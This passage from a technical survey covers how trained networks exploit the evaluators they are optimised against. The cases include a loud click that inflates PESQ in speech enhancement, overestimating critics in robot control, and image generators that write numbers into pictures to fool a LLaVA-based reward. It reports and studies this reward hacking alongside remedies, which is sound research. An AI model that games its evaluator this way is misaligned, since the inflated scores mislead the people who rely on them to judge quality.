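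The network, called the PESQetarian, achieved a PESQ score of 3.82 on Voice Bank recordings, which would have been state of the art. The same network trained with MSE scored 2.78, and the unprocessed noisy recordings scored 1.97. On POLQA, the successor to PESQ, the PESQetarian came last, with 1.46 against 3.87 for the MSE network and 3.11 for the noisy recordings.

Ten audio experts then rated ten recordings from 0 to 100 without knowing which system had produced each version. They preferred the MSE network and put the PESQetarian last, below the unprocessed noisy recordings, probably because it added high-pitched sounds. The words were still recognisable, and a speech recogniser made about as many errors on the PESQetarian's output as on the noisy recordings (8.5% of words, against 8.3%).

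To find other flaws in PESQ, de Oliveira and colleagues trained a network to raise PESQ while distorting the speech as much as possible. It learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. The recordings store each second of sound as 16,000 numbers, called samples, which ordinarily lie between −1 and 1. The researchers then made the click without a network by changing the first sample of each noisy recording to 666. This change alone raised average PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

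The click works because of how PESQ matches loudness. PESQ finds a recording's power by adding up the squares of all its samples. The square of 666 is about 444,000, while the squares of all the other samples in a three-second recording might add up to 120. The click then accounts for more than 99.9% of the measured power, so PESQ gets the level of the speech wrong and greatly underestimates the noise in it. The click doesn't affect the later steps, because they analyse the sound in short windows that fade to zero at their edges, and the click, as the very first sample, is multiplied by zero.

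The researchers repaired the flaw by replacing the sum of squares in torch-pesq with a measure based on the 85th percentile of the squared samples, which a single extreme value barely affects. The repaired version resisted the click and still had a correlation of 0.97 with real PESQ. The repair did not address the PESQetarian, which exploited a different weakness. A network's random starting weights can affect which weakness it exploits, so finding nothing wrong after one training run does not show that a metric is safe.

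The third experiment used no network. For each of six noisy recordings, de Oliveira and colleagues treated every sample as a separate adjustable number and followed the gradient of torch-pesq for 25,000 steps. They held the first and last few hundred samples fixed to prevent clicks.

| Average over six recordings | Noisy | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| torch-pesq | 1.89 | 4.40 |
| Real PESQ | 1.91 | 3.76 |
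| POLQA | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| Signal-to-distortion ratio (dB) | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| DNSMOS, a learned predictor of listeners' ratings | 2.63 | 2.08 |

The signal-to-distortion ratio compares the power of the part of the output that matches the clean speech with the power of the rest, so at 0.5 dB the two are nearly equal. The optimised recordings were distorted, and in places their noise was louder than before.

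Both gaps appear in these results. Torch-pesq and real PESQ scores were almost equal at the start and 0.64 apart at the end, so the optimisation had exploited small differences between the two versions of the formula. For some recordings, real PESQ eventually fell while the loss was still improving, as it had with Quality-Net. But even real PESQ had risen by 1.85 points while the other measures got worse, which points to a metric-to-human gap. PESQ would have given the clean original the top score in every case, but following its gradient from the noisy recording led to a different output.

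### PESQ as one term among several

Engineers usually add a PESQ term to losses that compare the output with clean speech, and rarely train on PESQ alone. The other losses limit how far the output can drift from the clean speech. For example, *Investigating training objective for flow matching-based speech enhancement* (2025) combines losses in this way, and warns that optimising PESQ directly can cause unnatural distortions.

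de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, tested whether the added term helps. They compared versions of two modern systems. SB-SGMSE+ came with no PESQ term, a moderate one or a strong one, calculated with torch-pesq. SEMamba came with or without a MetricGAN-style evaluator that learned PESQ during training. All five versions had trained on Voice Bank. The researchers tested them on matched recordings from the same collection and on mismatched recordings from a harder one, EARS-WHAM.

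| System | PESQ, matched | PESQ, mismatched | Signal-to-distortion ratio, matched (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy recordings | 1.97 | 1.24 | 8.4 |
| SB-SGMSE+, no PESQ term | 2.91 | 1.85 | 19.4 |
| SB-SGMSE+, moderate | 3.56 | 2.26 | 13.2 |
| SB-SGMSE+, strong | 3.73 | 2.32 | 7.7 |
| SEMamba, no PESQ term | 3.35 | 2.21 | 20.1 |
| SEMamba, with PESQ term | 3.42 | 2.16 | 19.7 |

Twelve audio experts, listening in a soundproof booth, chose the better version in each pair. They generally preferred the systems trained without PESQ. For SB-SGMSE+, the researchers converted the choices into a strength for each version, using the preference model that also underlies language-model reward models. The strengths were 0.534 without PESQ, 0.371 with the moderate PESQ term and 0.095 with the strong one. These imply that a listener would choose the version without PESQ over the version with the strong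 term in about 85% of pairs, and over the version with the moderate term in about 59%. For SEMamba, the preference for the version without PESQ was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

On matched recordings, SB-SGMSE+ did about equally well without PESQ and with the moderate PESQ term, and the two versions of SEMamba also did about as well as each other. The preference was clearer on mismatched recordings. A moderate PESQ term therefore seems to do little harm on matched recordings, but it didn't improve them for listeners. In 2019 listeners had preferred PESQ-trained networks, but those networks were weaker and their PESQ scores were much lower. The two sets of results are compatible if PESQ is a good guide to quality only up to a certain score, although the studies also differ in their networks, recordings and listeners.

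SEMamba shows most directly the limits of refreshing the evaluator. On matched recordings, its evaluator predicted an average PESQ of 3.34 for the finished network, close to the real 3.42. Training raised PESQ, but listeners did not prefer the result. Refreshing the evaluator with new PESQ labels reduces its error in predicting PESQ (r̂ − q), but not PESQ's own error in measuring quality (q − r). A sound that PESQ overrates gets the same inflated label every time, which a more accurate evaluator reproduces more closely.

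Refreshing the evaluator keeps its predictions close to the metric only for the kinds of recording used in the refreshing. On the mismatched collection, the evaluator predicted 1.75 when the real score was 2.16, and the enhancement model trained with it scored slightly lower on PESQ than the one trained without it.

The gap between PESQ and human ratings is easy to miss because researchers often check PESQ against measures that contain it. Many papers report composite scores for speech distortion, background noise and overall quality, all of which are calculated partly from PESQ. In the 2026 study's data, de Oliveira and colleagues found that PESQ accounted for 59%, 69% and 91% of the variation in these scores. The MetricGAN paper had cited high composite scores as a sign that PESQ training also improved other aspects of quality, but much of the agreement between PESQ and those scores may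 simply come from this overlap.

### Predictors fitted to listeners' ratings

An engineer can fit the evaluator to human ratings instead of PESQ scores. This removes PESQ's errors but brings back the problems of a frozen evaluator, since nobody can run a listening test after every round of training. Close, Hain and Goetze (2024), in *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks*, fitted such a predictor to three collections of rated speech. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.91 with listeners' ratings on three test sets, higher than that of NISQA, a widely used predictor.

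An enhancement network trained only on the frozen predictor's score produced output that scored 0.88 on a scale with a maximum of 1, although clean speech scored only 0.67. The output's PESQ was 1.43, below the noisy input's 1.97, and the sound was meaningless and did not resemble the input at all.

Mixing in a conventional loss prevented this collapse, but the networks still added a speech-like noise to the first half second of recordings, and the noise became more prominent as the predictor was given more weight in the loss. Close and colleagues concluded that the predictor had learned to give higher scores to recordings with such a sound. Most recordings in the collection begin with a short pause, so adding the same sound at the start could raise the score of nearly all of them.

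The same kind of failure occurred in the 2023 CHiME-7 challenge, in which teams enhanced recordings of real dinner parties. Close and colleagues recount that the entry with the best DNSMOS scores, which had used a MetricGAN-style method to optimise DNSMOS directly, came last among the entries in the listening test. *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task* (Leglaive, Fraticelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that only one of the four systems in that test improved overall quality over the unprocessed recordings. Learned predictors that work without a clean original agreed poorly with the listeners, while older formulas, including PESQ, agreed better. PESQ can therefore still be a reasonable way to compare systems that did not train on it.

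Combining several predictors makes each one's flaws harder to exploit. In *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), DNSMOS rose implausibly when a network was trained on that score alone. Adding speaker similarity and a comparison of speech features to the reward reduced the exploitation, though the reward weights needed careful tuning. In *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (2026), listeners preferred a network trained on two quality predictors and a speech recogniser's accuracy over networks trained on any one of the three.

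Predictors also differ widely in how easy they are to exploit. Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, trained an attacker to make small changes to speech that raise a frozen predictor's score. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the score by more than 0.3 points on a five-point scale and made at least one independent measure worse. The attacks succeeded on 90% of recordings with NISQA, 14% with DNSMOS and 6% with UTMOS. The predictors' accuracy on familiar data did not indicate which ones would be easier to exploit.

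Alavi and Williamson also used a policy gradient to train an enhancement network on a frozen predictor, and the result resembled the Quality-Net failure. The predicted rating rose by 0.26, while PESQ fell by 0.23 and the signal-to-distortion ratio fell by 6.1 dB. They then retrained the predictor to score successful attacks below the original speech. A network trained on the new predictor gained as much predicted quality and lost only 0.03 in PESQ, but its signal-to-distortion ratio still fell by 5.8 dB. They ran no listening test, so it is unclear whether the speech sounded any better.

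## Predictors that score a network's weights or actions

Researchers have mostly tested evaluators of whole networks on robot controllers. A controller, which reinforcement learning calls a *policy*, maps the robot's state, such as joint angles and speeds, to an action, such as a force at each joint. Its true score J(θ) is its return. With a good enough evaluator, an engineer could improve a controller by gradient ascent without running the robot.

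### Policy Evaluation Networks

Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation Networks*, built such an evaluator in three steps.

1. Generate many controllers with random weights, run each one many times in a simulator, and record the returns.
2. Fit the evaluator to predict the returns from the controller. It divides the range of returns into equal bins and gives each bin a probability, and Ĵ(θ) is the average of the bins' midpoints weighted by those probabilities.
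3. Start from a new random controller and repeatedly add η · ∂Ĵ/∂θ to its weights, where η is a small step size.

The first test was a problem with two states and two actions, small enough to calculate J exactly. The evaluator learned from 20 controllers. Its gradients closely matched the true ones except near the edges of the space, and 100 steps of gradient ascent reached the optimum. This was an easy case because each controller was a point in a two-dimensional space, which 20 examples cover well.

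A plain list of weights is an awkward input for larger networks, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the list but not the network's behaviour. A layer of 30 units has about 2.7 × 10³² such orderings. Harb and colleagues instead gave the evaluator a *fingerprint*, which consists of the controller's responses to a few artificial inputs called *probing states*. The probing states begin as random noise, and gradient descent adjusts them along with the evaluator's weights so that the responses predict the return as well as possible. With 20 probing states and two possible actions, the fingerprint has 40 numbers, however many weights the controller has. Every step is differentiable, so the evaluator's gradient still reaches θ.

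A fingerprint also removes one way to exploit the evaluator. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) explains that the fingerprint's gradient points only in directions that change the controller's responses, so ascent ignores weight changes that don't affect them. But the evaluator has no information about behaviour outside the probing states, so a change that raises the predicted score can still make the controller worse in the states the robot visits.

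The next test was CartPole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Harb and colleagues generated 1,000 random controllers and ran each one 100 times. They left out any controller with an average return above 30 out of a possible 100, so ascent had to improve on every controller in the evaluator's data. With linear controllers, 100 steps of ascent reached a return of about 70, and fingerprints did no better than lists of weights. This is expected, because a linear controller's response to a probing state is a weighted sum of its weights, and the evaluator's first layer could compute that sum from the list. With controllers that had a hidden layer of 30 units, ascent failed when the evaluator used the list of weights, but with fingerprints it brought all five starting controllers close to the optimum within 400 steps.

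In Swimmer, a simulated worm moves forward by bending its joints. The evaluator learned from 2,000 controllers with 500 runs each. After 1,000 steps of ascent, all five controllers had higher returns than the published results of three standard reinforcement learning methods, and the best reached about 250. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because the standard methods give less weight to later rewards, which Harb and colleagues say makes them do poorly on Swimmer in particular.

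The evaluator was frozen during ascent, but after every step the algorithm ran the controller in the simulator and recorded its true return. At the end it kept the controller with the highest return, so if true performance had risen and then collapsed, it would have kept a controller from before the collapse. Harb and colleagues warn that ascent can enter regions where the evaluator had few training examples, and they recommend limiting the number of steps and checking regularly that performance is still improving. Their results are good evidence that the gradient is useful, but they do not establish that an engineer could follow it without measuring true performance.

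### Frozen and refreshed predictors of whole networks

*General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) reports a harder test of a frozen evaluator, which predicted the loss of small handwritten-digit classifiers on labelled images. The evaluator learned only from networks with at most 12% accuracy, when guessing gives about 10%. Starting from a new random network, gradient ascent through this evaluator reached about 65% test accuracy without any more labelled data. The evaluator's predictions were quite accurate for about 80 steps, after which performance degraded. As with Quality-Net, the early steps were useful, but an engineer would need the true score to know when to stop. With an evaluator refreshed throughout training, accuracy reached 82.5% with 10 probing states and 87% with 50.

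Faccio and colleagues also applied the refreshed method to simulated robots. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it reached an average return of 2,969, compared with 1,634 for DDPG, a standard method that evaluates individual actions. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it reached 3,067, compared with 10,695 for DDPG. They attribute DDPG's advantage on HalfCheetah to being able to credit parts of a run. An evaluator of whole networks learns from one number per run, with no information about which actions helped.

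An evaluator can work from the full list of weights if it has enough data. In *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) trained the four-legged Ant robot in up to 4,096 simulations at once, each with a slightly different controller. They updated the evaluator using only the latest batch of results. At this scale, the full list of weights gave better results than fingerprints with 200 probing states, and the method was competitive with standard ones. It needed at least 2,048 simulations at once, and with fewer it struggled to reach a quarter of the maximum return.

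Bohlinger and Peters also had to clip every controller weight to between −0.1 and 0.1, because the weights otherwise kept growing. They may have grown because the predicted return kept rising with the size of the weights, beyond the range in the evaluator's data. Bohlinger and Peters do not test this explanation, but they report that the evaluator gives good gradients when the data cover the space of weights well and clipping keeps that space small.

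### Adjusting a few parameters instead of all of them

Another way to improve coverage is to give the optimiser fewer numbers to change. *MetricOpt* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) froze the weights of a trained image classifier and added 128 *adapter* parameters that rescale and shift its internal signals. An evaluator predicts the classifier's error rate from these 128 numbers alone. The researchers trained it on data from many 200-step fine-tuning runs, measuring the error rate at only ten points in each run and estimating the values in between.

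At each step, *MetricOpt* tries a few random changes to the parameters, partly concentrated along recent gradients of the ordinary loss, instead of following the evaluator's gradient directly. For each change δ, it compares the predicted error at φ + δ and φ − δ, where φ is the current parameters, and moves toward the lower one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the error rate fell from 7.51% to 6.63%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same parameters reached only 7.19%, even though the researchers measured the error at every step and kept the best result. On ImageNet, a much larger set, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 74.9%, or to 74.4% with an evaluator trained on CIFAR-10.

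The search may have avoided exploiting the evaluator because its runs were short, began at a good classifier and resembled the runs in the evaluator's data. The ordinary loss probably wasn't the reason, since removing it barely affected the result on CIFAR-10, although the search became more than five times slower without it. Having few parameters also helps. By the earlier estimate of 0.8√n, a coordinated change to 128 parameters can raise a linear error about 9 times as much as a random one, compared with about 57 times for a controller with 5,126 weights.

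### Optimising without new measurements

In *offline optimisation*, the engineer has a fixed collection of designs with measured scores and cannot measure anything new until the search ends. A design x might be a molecule, a robot's body or the weights of a controller. The simplest method fits an evaluator r̂ to the collection and then applies gradient ascent to the design itself:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + η · ∂r̂/∂x, with the slope measured at xₖ.

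A small dataset leaves much of r̂'s slope undetermined. Hopper Controller, a standard test problem, provides 3,200 controllers with 5,126 weights each. These controllers can differ in at most 3,199 independent directions, so there are at least 1,927 directions in which they do not vary. The data give no evidence about the true slope in those directions. The fitted r̂ still has a slope there, which depends on the evaluator's architecture and random initial weights, and gradient ascent follows that slope. Each step can move the controller further from every measured example, and no new measurement corrects the error.

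Trabucco and colleagues proposed *conservative objective models* (COMs), evaluators trained to predict lower scores for the inputs that gradient ascent would reach.

1. Take designs from the collection and move each one by 50 steps of gradient ascent through the current evaluator. Call the result x₅₀.
2. Update the evaluator to reduce the loss

E[(r̂(x) − y)²] + α(E[r̂(x₅₀)] − E[r̂(x)]),

where x is a design from the collection and y is its measured score. The squared term fits the known scores. The term with x₅₀ lowers the predictions for the designs that ascent has just found, and the last term raises the predictions for designs in the collection so that the evaluator does not simply underrate everything. The method resembles training a classifier on adversarial examples, except that nobody knows the correct scores of the new designs. It assumes that they deserve lower ones.

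The weight α controls how conservative the evaluator's predictions are. If α is too small, the evaluator still overrates some designs, and if it is too large, the search cannot leave the collection. The algorithm adjusts α to limit the average difference between r̂(x₅₀) and r̂(x). For continuous designs, the limit is half a standard deviation of the measured scores. The final search starts from the best design in the collection and also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly where training has lowered the predictions. Trabucco and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α and some smoothness assumptions, the average prediction for the designs x₅₀ is no higher than their average true score, though the evaluator can still overrate individual designs.

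### Results on seven design problems

Trabucco and colleagues tested COMs on seven problems and reported the true scores of the best and median of the 128 designs each method proposed. Judged by the best design, COMs were at or near the top on four problems. Their normalised average was 0.985, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent and 0.852 for ascent through the average of several evaluators. The median better indicates what an engineer would get by accepting a design without testing it.

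| Design problem | Best design in the data | Plain ascent, median | COMs, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| DNA sequence, 50 letters | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| Ant's body | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| Body of D'Kitty, another robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopper's controller weights | 1.0 | 0.092 | 0.375 |

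On the seventh problem, the design of a fluorescent protein, the two methods' best designs both scored 0.864.

Caution helped most on the three robot problems, where plain ascent usually produced designs far worse than the best one in the data. But plain ascent gave better median results for the short DNA sequences and the superconductors. There are only 65,536 DNA sequences of eight letters, so an optimiser has little room to move away from the data.

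For the superconductors, the longer DNA sequences and the protein, the "true" score came from another fitted model, because the benchmark had no way to make and test new designs. *ExPT* (2023) found that the superconductor model's predictions correlated only weakly with the measured values in the data, so it excluded that problem. The two robot bodies are stronger evidence because a simulator scored them directly.

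### A controller's weights as the design

Hopper Controller comes from *Design-Bench* (2022), the collection of test problems that Trabucco and colleagues used. The design is the weights of a controller with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the true score is the controller's total reward over one simulated run of 1,000 time steps. The best of the 128 controllers from plain ascent scored 1.035, slightly above the best in the data, but the median scored only 0.092. An engineer could therefore find a good controller by running all 128 and keeping the best, but one picked at random would probably be poor. Policy Evaluation Networks relied on real runs in the same way.

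Ascent on the average of several evaluators did better, with a best score of 1.586 and a median of 0.243. COMs had a median of 0.375, and their best controller scored about 1.3 times as high as the best from any competing method. COMs were also less sensitive to when the search stopped. Plain ascent could do well with a hand-picked number of steps, but its performance soon fell if the search continued past that point.

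These numbers may be unreliable because the Hopper data contain a labelling error. *Generative Pretraining for Black-Box Optimization* (2022) reports that the recorded returns ranged from 88 to 1,362, while rerunning the same controllers gave returns from 56 to 787. *ROMO* (2023) traced the discrepancy to a scoring program that was given raw inputs instead of rescaled ones. If 0 and 1 on the benchmark's scale stand for the lowest and highest recorded returns, the best controller in the data would score only about 0.55 when rerun. The comparison between plain ascent and COMs is still informative because both used the same data, but wrong labels may explain part of plain ascent's poor result.

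Several later studies omit the problem, including *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024). *Generative Refinement for Low-Budget Black-Box Optimization* (2026) still uses it, but its optimiser can obtain new scores during the search. Those scores come from a model fitted to the benchmark's data, so a high result is itself a proxy score.

### Critics and overestimation

Most reinforcement learning for robots uses critics, which read actions instead of weights. The controller that trains against a critic is the *actor*. The critic's estimate Q̂(s, a) is the predicted return from taking action a in state s and then following the actor. If the actor has no randomness, its gradient is

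∂J/∂θ ≈ E[ ∂a/∂θ · ∂Q̂/∂a ],

where a is the actor's action in state s and the average is over the states it visits. This is direct gradient training with the action as the network's output.

The critic cannot wait for the end of every run, so it learns partly from its own predictions. After an action earns a reward and leads to a new state s′, training moves Q̂(s, a) toward the target

reward + γ · Q̂(s′, a′),

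where a′ is the actor's action in s′ and γ is again the weight on future rewards. Because of the optimizer's curse, the actor tends to choose overrated actions, and the inflated prediction then becomes part of the next target. Suppose selection adds 0.1 to every target and γ is 0.99. The overestimate b then grows until b = 0.1 + 0.99b, which gives b = 10, a hundred times the original error.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) introduced a widely used correction in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. Their method, TD3, trains two critics and puts the lower of their two predictions in the target:

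reward + γ · min(Q̂₁(s′, a′), Q̂₂(s′, a′)).

In the earlier example of three options that are all worth zero, the first critic's prediction for its top-rated option averages 0.85. If a second critic with independent errors scores that option too, the lower of the two predictions averages about −0.18, so a large overestimate becomes a small underestimate. An underestimate usually does less damage, because the actor moves away from underrated actions and toward overrated ones. TD3 also adds a little noise to the action in the target, which averages the critic's predictions over nearby actions and smooths out narrow peaks.

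Taking the lower of the two critics' predictions only helps where the critics disagree. Critics that learn from the same experience can make the same error, and if both predictions are equally inflated, the minimum is too.

### Fresh experience and fixed datasets

If the actor can keep acting, its mistakes produce the data needed to correct the critic, as in MetricGAN. For example, if the critic overrates a sudden jump, the actor starts making the robot jump, the robot falls, and training on the low rewards lowers the critic's estimate. These corrections fall mostly on the actions the actor is currently most likely to choose, where an overestimate does the most harm.

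With a fixed dataset, the actor never tries the jump, so the overestimate remains. The error can also spread to actions in the data. The critic's target for a recorded action includes a prediction for the actor's next action a′, which may be missing from the data. If that prediction is inflated, it raises the prediction for the recorded action.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine, 2020) addresses this by adding a term to the critic's loss that lowers predictions for actions the critic rates highly and raises them for actions in the dataset. Trabucco and colleagues took the idea for COMs from this method. Researchers have since applied the same kind of pessimism to reward models for language.

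Fresh experience helps only while it resembles what the actor currently does. In *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2025) analysed a critic that takes the controller as an input along with the state and action. For critics that are linear in fixed features, they proved that the bound on the gradient's error grows as the actor moves away from the controller for which the critic was last fitted. Their algorithm therefore refits the critic once the actor has moved too far, and collects new experience when the old experience covers the current controller too poorly.

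They also found that using all the stored data equally reduces random error, which is a reason to keep some older experience. Newer data usually cover the current controller better, though, so the critic can learn in fewer updates. Reusing some old outputs also helped MetricGAN+.

Recent systems refit their critics much more intensively than the original TD3. Bai and colleagues compared their method with strengthened versions of TD3 and SAC, another standard method. All of them used ten critics and updated them ten times for each actor update. The strengthened versions did much better than the originals on simulated dogs and humanoids. The new method matched or exceeded them on all eight tasks without taking the minimum of two critics. Taking the minimum is therefore not essential with many critics that are updated often, but the new method also gives the critic the controller as input, and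 the experiments do not separate the effect of this input from the effects of using more critics and updating them more often.

### Training a controller to be easy to evaluate

An engineer can also penalise the gap between the prediction and the true score directly. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers to maximise

J − β · E[(V − V̂)²],

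where V is the true return from a given starting state, V̂ is the evaluator's prediction of it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The evaluator makes its prediction from the controller's returns in a few short test scenarios, five in most of the experiments. This is similar to a fingerprint, but it uses results instead of single responses.

With a fixed evaluator, a larger β made the predictions more accurate but lowered the returns. Deshmukh and colleagues proved that, with any fixed evaluator, raising β cannot improve the return of the best solution. The controller can reduce the error only by moving toward behaviour that the evaluator already predicts well, even if other behaviour would bring higher returns. Updating the evaluator during training largely prevented the drop in returns. In three simple video games, returns stayed close to those of ordinary training, and the prediction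 error generally remained low.

On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the average prediction error was 13.9, compared with 35.3 for the best standard way of estimating returns from recorded data. On Ant, the error was slightly higher than the best standard method's, at 16.5 compared with 15.8. The penalty requires measured returns throughout training, so it cannot replace them. It is most useful when an engineer can run the controller during training and wants a quick, reliable estimate of its performance afterwards.

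## Image generators trained through a reward model

Image generation is a good place to compare direct gradients with policy gradients, because researchers have used both to train the same generator against the same evaluators. Most of these generators are *diffusion models*, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. To train one, engineers add noise to ordinary images and teach a network to predict that noise from the noisy image and its caption. To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise, y₅₀, removes some of the noise it predicts to get y₄₉, and repeats this until it reaches the finished image, y₀. Every step uses the same weights θ and takes the user's text description, the *prompt*, as an input. Most of the experiments below use Stable Diffusion, an openly available model.

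Four evaluators recur in these experiments, and all score finished images. The LAION aesthetic predictor, fitted to 176,000 human ratings, scores an image from 1 to 10 and ignores the prompt. Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), PickScore and ImageReward take the prompt into account and were fitted to people's choices between images made for the same prompt.

### Sending the gradient back through the denoising steps

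*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a reward model of the same name, trained on 136,892 comparisons between images. The model picked the image people preferred in 65% of test pairs, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. It could judge an image only once most of the noise was gone. In a 40-step denoising process, all images scored low until step 15, and good ones stood out clearly only after step 30. The paper's training method, ReFL, works around this limitation.

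1. Run the denoising steps without recording gradients, and stop at a random point between steps 30 and 40.
2. Have the network predict the finished image from there in a single jump.
3. Score the prediction with ImageReward, and pass the gradient back through ImageReward and that one step to the weights.

Xu and colleagues also mixed in the ordinary noise-prediction loss, because the model otherwise overfitted quickly.

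Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, introduced DRaFT, which completes all the steps and scores the real finished image. In its full version, the gradient passes back through all 50 steps. The step that produced yₜ contributes

∂r̂/∂y₀ · ∂y₀/∂y₁ · ∂y₁/∂y₂ · … · ∂yₜ₋₁/∂yₜ · ∂yₜ/∂θ,

where the last factor is the direct effect of the weights on yₜ.

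This calculation needs a lot of memory. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated that their similar method, AlignProp, would need about 1,000 gigabytes if it stored every intermediate result. They reduced this to 15 gigabytes by recomputing most of those results when needed and by training about 800,000 added weights (LoRA weights) instead of the model's 800 million. DRaFT uses the same two techniques.

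The long product also makes training unstable. If each factor enlarges the gradient by 20%, 50 of them enlarge it about 9,000 times. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew sharply as they included more steps, so they tried limiting the product to the last K steps. They trained each version for 10,000 updates on HPSv2.

| Denoising steps included in the gradient | Average HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
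| None (original model) | 0.270 |
| 50 | 0.303 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.347 |

Once the long gradient covered more than 30 steps, the short gradient was nearly perpendicular to it. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes the long gradient as unbiased and the short one as biased but needing less memory. The short gradient still raised the score more. It also changed the model's behavior in the early steps, because every step uses the same weights.

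AlignProp gave a conflicting result. With the full gradient, the model produced the same image for every prompt within two training epochs. Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore chose a random cut-off between 0 and 50 steps for each update. This reached an average reward of 3.30 on HPSv2, compared with 3.14 for a fixed cut-off of ten steps and 2.91 for a fixed cut-off of one, so including more steps helped in their experiments. The best cut-off may depend on how tightly the engineer limits the size of each gradient, because Clark and colleagues found that a tight limit helped the 50-step version a great deal but made almost no difference to the one-step version.

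### What overoptimised images look like

When DRaFT trained a model to raise an aesthetic score, the images first improved and then converged on nearly identical high-scoring pictures, even with the shortened gradient. Training on HPSv2 made images more colourful and less like photographs, and the model sometimes added elaborate detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. When Clark and colleagues trained on CLIP's score for how well an image matches its caption, the score rose but the images got worse after many updates.

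Texture-like noise appeared most clearly when the reward was an exact measure. Clark and colleagues rewarded images that JPEG compresses badly, and the model filled its images with fine texture and drew an octopus with more than eight arms. The measure itself rewards noise, so the result wasn't caused by an error in a learned evaluator.

Some evaluators score an image without using the prompt, so a model trained on them can learn to ignore the prompt without being penalised. The aesthetic predictor, for example, gives a beautiful painting of a dog the same score whether the user asked for a dog or a shark.

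Researchers disagree about why the images become nearly identical. Clark and colleagues attribute it to deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that it follows from maximising an average score, even if the evaluator has no flaws. Suppose one picture of a dog deserves 8.1 and a thousand others deserve 8.0. A model gets the highest average by producing the first picture every time. The argument holds for a model that can produce any distribution of images, so a loss of variety is not by itself evidence of exploitation. Worse images and ignored prompts are better evidence. This is also why one attempted remedy failed. Clark and colleagues randomly switched off up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units during training, and the images still converged, because switching off units only replaces one score with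 another, and maximising the new score has the same effect.

### Policy gradients exploit evaluators too

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, developed DDPO, which trains the same kind of model with a policy gradient. Nobody can easily calculate the probability that a diffusion model produces a particular finished image. But if each step adds a little random noise, the probability of going from yₜ to yₜ₋₁ follows a normal distribution and is easy to calculate. DDPO treats each step as a separate decision and uses

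∂Ĵ/∂θ = E[ r̂(y₀) · Σₜ ∂log p(yₜ₋₁ | yₜ; θ)/∂θ ],

where p(yₜ₋₁ | yₜ; θ) is the probability of that step. Like any policy gradient, DDPO does not need the evaluator's slope, so the evaluator can be a chain of programs.

In one evaluator, LLaVA, a model that reads images and writes text, described each picture, and a second program scored how closely the description matched the prompt. Training on this score helped the image generator draw scenes it had never managed before, such as a dolphin riding a bike. But when prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture, which misled LLaVA about the count. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

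The same trick works for many prompts, which makes it easy for training to find. Black and colleagues had no automatic way to detect such failures, so they looked through saved versions of each model and chose the last one before the images deteriorated.

### Judging the result with a second reward model

Looking through images by hand is slow, so researchers often use *cross-reward evaluation*, in which they train the generator on one reward model and score its images with another. If both scores rise, the improvement probably doesn't depend on errors specific to the first model. If the training score rises and the other falls, overoptimisation is the likely explanation.

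Black and colleagues trained a model on ImageReward and checked it with the aesthetic predictor. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 scored images, although the model still made good pictures at 20,000. Clark and colleagues measured how much of the gain from training on one reward model carried over to another. Training on HPSv2 with the one-step gradient raised the HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.347, while training on PickScore raised it only to 0.288, about a quarter of that gain. Some of the difference may be due to taste rather than exploitation, because two groups of people can prefer different styles. Still, the best of the other generators in their comparison scored only 0.279, so training on HPSv2 had taken the images well outside the usual range of scores.

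A second reward model can share the first one's mistakes. HPSv2 and PickScore were both fine-tuned from the same large CLIP model, using different collections of human choices. An image that exploits a flaw in the original CLIP model could therefore score well on both. ImageReward was fine-tuned from BLIP, so it is a more independent check on the other two.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, made cross-reward evaluation systematic by plotting the second score against the training score, so they could compare methods at the same training score regardless of how long each took to reach it. They used ImageReward to check models trained on the aesthetic predictor, PickScore to check models trained on HPSv2, and HPSv2 to check models trained on PickScore. The ImageReward check is stronger evidence because ImageReward and the aesthetic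 predictor have less in common than HPSv2 and PickScore.

### Whether direct gradients exploit faster

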